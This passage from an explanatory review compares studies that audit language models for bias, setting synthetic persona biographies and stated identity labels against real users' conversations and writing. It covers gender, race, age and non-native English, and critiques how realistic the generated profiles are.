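| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender result is fairly trustworthy, but the low rates of racial stereotypes are less trustworthy, especially for Hispanic names, because GPT-4o and the human raters often disagreed about which answers were stereotypes.

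Two other features of the study limit what it shows about persona audits in general. The team removed refusals from the stereotype analysis and checked them separately, because chance refusals in around 1% of replies would obscure stereotypes that appear in 0.1%. It also sent each profile with the instructions that ChatGPT used for its custom profiles. These told the model that the profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should acknowledge the profile only if a request was directly related to it. An auditor who sends the same model only a biography omits those instructions, which could matter a lot, given how much a similar instruction changed Akpinar and colleagues' results.

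The study suggests that a user's name alone rarely changes the quality of ChatGPT's answers. This doesn't contradict the MIT findings, because the study didn't vary schooling or nationality.

### Real people, standard questions

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal took the whole PRISM collection, which has conversations by 1,396 real people, and added one of their own questions to the end of each conversation. The traits and the earlier writing are the participants' own, but the final question is artificial because it has the same wording for everyone and often changes the subject abruptly.

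Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both gave different answers to different groups. In some subject areas, more than half the questions showed a significant difference between Black and White users or between women and men, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But for medical and legal advice, the team had selected the questions on which each model was least certain. Small changes to a prompt can change such answers, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

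The average gaps were small. The largest difference in recommended salary by gender or ethnicity was just over \$400, compared with \$1,611 when users stated their ethnicity in the study by Weeber and colleagues.

The two methods give opposite results for age. Kearney, Binns and Gal found that older people got lower salary recommendations and less advice to see a doctor. But users who stated that they were older got higher salary recommendations and more advice to see a doctor, so an audit based on stated ages would have flagged the wrong group.

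The two studies that used real conversations also sometimes disagree with each other, though they share a collection and many of their questions. Kearney, Binns and Gal found that the models told non-binary users less often than men that they qualified for benefits, while Weeber and colleagues found the reverse. The studies' use of different models could explain this, as could the choice of five conversations per persona.

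Data from real people can also confound race with nationality, a problem that synthetic biographies can avoid. Nearly all the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, and nearly all the African participants were Black, so a gap between Black and White users could be an effect of nationality. The participants were also taking part in research, and many were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial, so they may have revealed more about themselves than people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

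### Non-native English, with and without a label

Two studies of non-native English each simulate a different half of the situation. Zhou and colleagues re-tested the MIT claim about English on about 174,000 real requests, but a model produced the non-native English by translating from Chinese. The translations imitated four levels of skill in each of five aspects of writing, including vocabulary, organisation and content.

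The content scale is the least realistic part. At the lowest level, the translation had to contain ideas that were vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate, but someone with a small English vocabulary may know exactly what they want. The people behind these requests had also chosen to write in Chinese, so nobody knows how they would have written in English. To grade the English, the team used another model, whose scores correlated at only 0.47 with the proficiency levels of 656 texts by real learners.

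Within those limits, improving one aspect of the prompt by one level raised the quality of the reply by a fifth to two thirds as much as making the answering model ten times larger did.

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, instead recruited 124 native and non-native speakers of English, who wrote 12,519 prompts. The writers and their English are real, but the researchers set the tasks. For example, a participant might see a multiple-choice task and the desired answer, and then have to write a question that would lead to that answer.

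The writing alone made little difference on tasks with one correct answer. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. When inferring a rating from a food review, all five models did better for non-native writers (84% against 77% for GPT-4o), partly because they overestimated how positive native speakers' reviews were. All five also did better for non-native writers on tasks that required a longer text.

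The team then told the models to respond as if they were interacting with a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. These are Claude 3 Sonnet's percentages of correct answers on the tasks with one correct answer:

| Writer | No label | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 87 | 88 | 63 |
| Non-native speaker | 87 | 63 | 87 |

Sonnet's accuracy depended almost entirely on the label and hardly at all on who had written the prompt, partly because it sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Indonesian when the label described the user as a non-native speaker. An auditor who tested only the label would have predicted a 25-point drop in accuracy for non-native speakers, whose actual writing lowered accuracy by less than one point.

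This is the most direct evidence here that a description of a user can fail to predict how a model treats the real person, because Reusens and colleagues tested the description and the person's own writing on the same tasks. It is also an extreme case, since the gap with correct labels was 3 points or less in the other four models. An instruction to respond as if to a non-native speaker is a stronger cue than a biography that mentions someone's first language. Most of the participants also rated their own English as advanced, so people with weaker English might lose more from their writing alone.

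### The case for biographies

Some evidence favours synthetic profiles. According to Weeber and colleagues, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared explicit user profiles with the experience of a diverse group of real users of two commercial models, and found the profiles a promising way to simulate real users. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covered only thirteen questions, too few to establish that profiles work for the range of things people ask.

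Eloundou and colleagues compared the rate of harmful stereotypes for a profile that stated "I'm a woman" with the rate for female names. Across 12 tasks, the two rates had a correlation of 0.98, so an auditor could have used either to find the tasks with the most stereotyping. It is unclear which rates were higher, because the paper's text describes those for stated profiles as lower, while the axes of its chart show them as higher.

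Chatbot memory is a stronger reason to think that persona prompts resemble real use. If a chatbot stores "The user is a single mother with two jobs" and adds it to later conversations, the model receives something much like a persona prompt. For that user, a stated biography would be a more realistic cue than a past conversation. Some people also describe themselves in their settings. Stated identities that seemed contrived a few years ago are becoming a normal part of the input.

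The argument supports some biographies better than others. A stored memory usually appears in the system prompt, not in the user's message. When Weeber and colleagues put the stated identity in the system prompt, at least one pair of personas differed significantly in 10 of the 24 combinations, about half as many as when the user stated it. A stored memory may also come with an instruction to ignore it unless it's relevant, as ChatGPT's custom profiles do. And because a memory contains what the user happened to mention, an auditor who wants to imitate one would need to know how often chatbots store a person's schooling or nationality, and in what words.

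*The Personalization Trap*, the study of how well models understand emotions, tested profiles in this form. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with the profile of a privileged user and 77.4% with that of a disadvantaged one. Most of the drop came from having any profile. The 2.7-point gap between the two kinds of user was less than one question, because the test had 33 questions left after the researchers removed unsuitable ones. If these profiles resemble real memories, the drop in accuracy for all users may be a more urgent problem than the gap between them.

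### Whether people can tell a realistic profile

The synthetic biographies probably do not resemble real memories. In one pair, the privileged user is a historian with an endowed chair, a restored Georgian townhouse and a collection of antique maps. The disadvantaged user teaches at three community colleges, rents a mouldy basement and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. Such people may exist, but the contrast between them is extreme, and few users would tell a chatbot all of this.

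The researchers asked human annotators to judge the profiles. According to the paper's appendix, 93% found the generated profiles more realistic than real PRISM participants' descriptions of themselves. The researchers concluded that their profiles were realistic.

The result supports nearly the opposite conclusion. The PRISM descriptions came from real people, so a sound test of realism should not have ranked them below invented ones. The annotators were probably rewarding detail and a coherent story, which language models supply readily and real people often leave out. A caricature could score well for the same reason, because it matches what the raters already expect such a person to be like. (The paper's main text attaches the 93% to a comparison with Persona Hub, the collection from which the team took its base profiles. If that is the correct version, the figure reveals nothing about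 real self-descriptions.)

Other evidence suggests that generated profiles differ from real ones. Weeber and colleagues cite a comparison by Venkit and colleagues (2026), who found that language models overuse racial markers and culturally coded language when they write personas. A model that reads such a profile gets much stronger cues about race and culture than most real users would give.

A better check would compare the profiles with what users disclose. With users' permission, an auditor could collect stored memories or profile settings and measure how long they are, which traits they mention and how often. The auditor could then write biographies with the same properties. This would show that the input is realistic, but not that the model treats real users the same way it treats the biographies.

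### Which people the personas stand for

Many persona studies don't specify a group against which their results could be checked. In their review of 63 such studies, Batzner and colleagues found that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and 30 mentioned no demographic traits in the main text. Gender appeared in 25 studies and education in 14, but economic status and language appeared in only 5 each, even though the MIT findings concern education and language.

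The review also found that studies based on real chats mostly used modified versions of a single collection, PersonaChat. The people in conversation data therefore may not resemble a chatbot's users.

These figures describe persona research in general more than they describe audits. The review covered selected conferences from January 2023 to April 2025 and searched for the word "persona", so it would have missed audits described only in terms of names or user profiles. Only 18% of the studies were mainly about bias or fairness. A study of fictional film characters has no real population to represent, so it shouldn't count as a failure.

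The most useful part of the review for audits is its checklist, on which researchers state the task, the target population and the source of the personas. Instead of "less educated users", which is too vague to check, an auditor could specify "adults in the United States without a high school diploma who ask a chatbot about their health". The auditor could then survey such people, base the biographies on their answers and, with their consent, collect some of their real questions. Even a few hundred questions would be enough to see whether the biographies and the real writing change the model's answers in the same direction.
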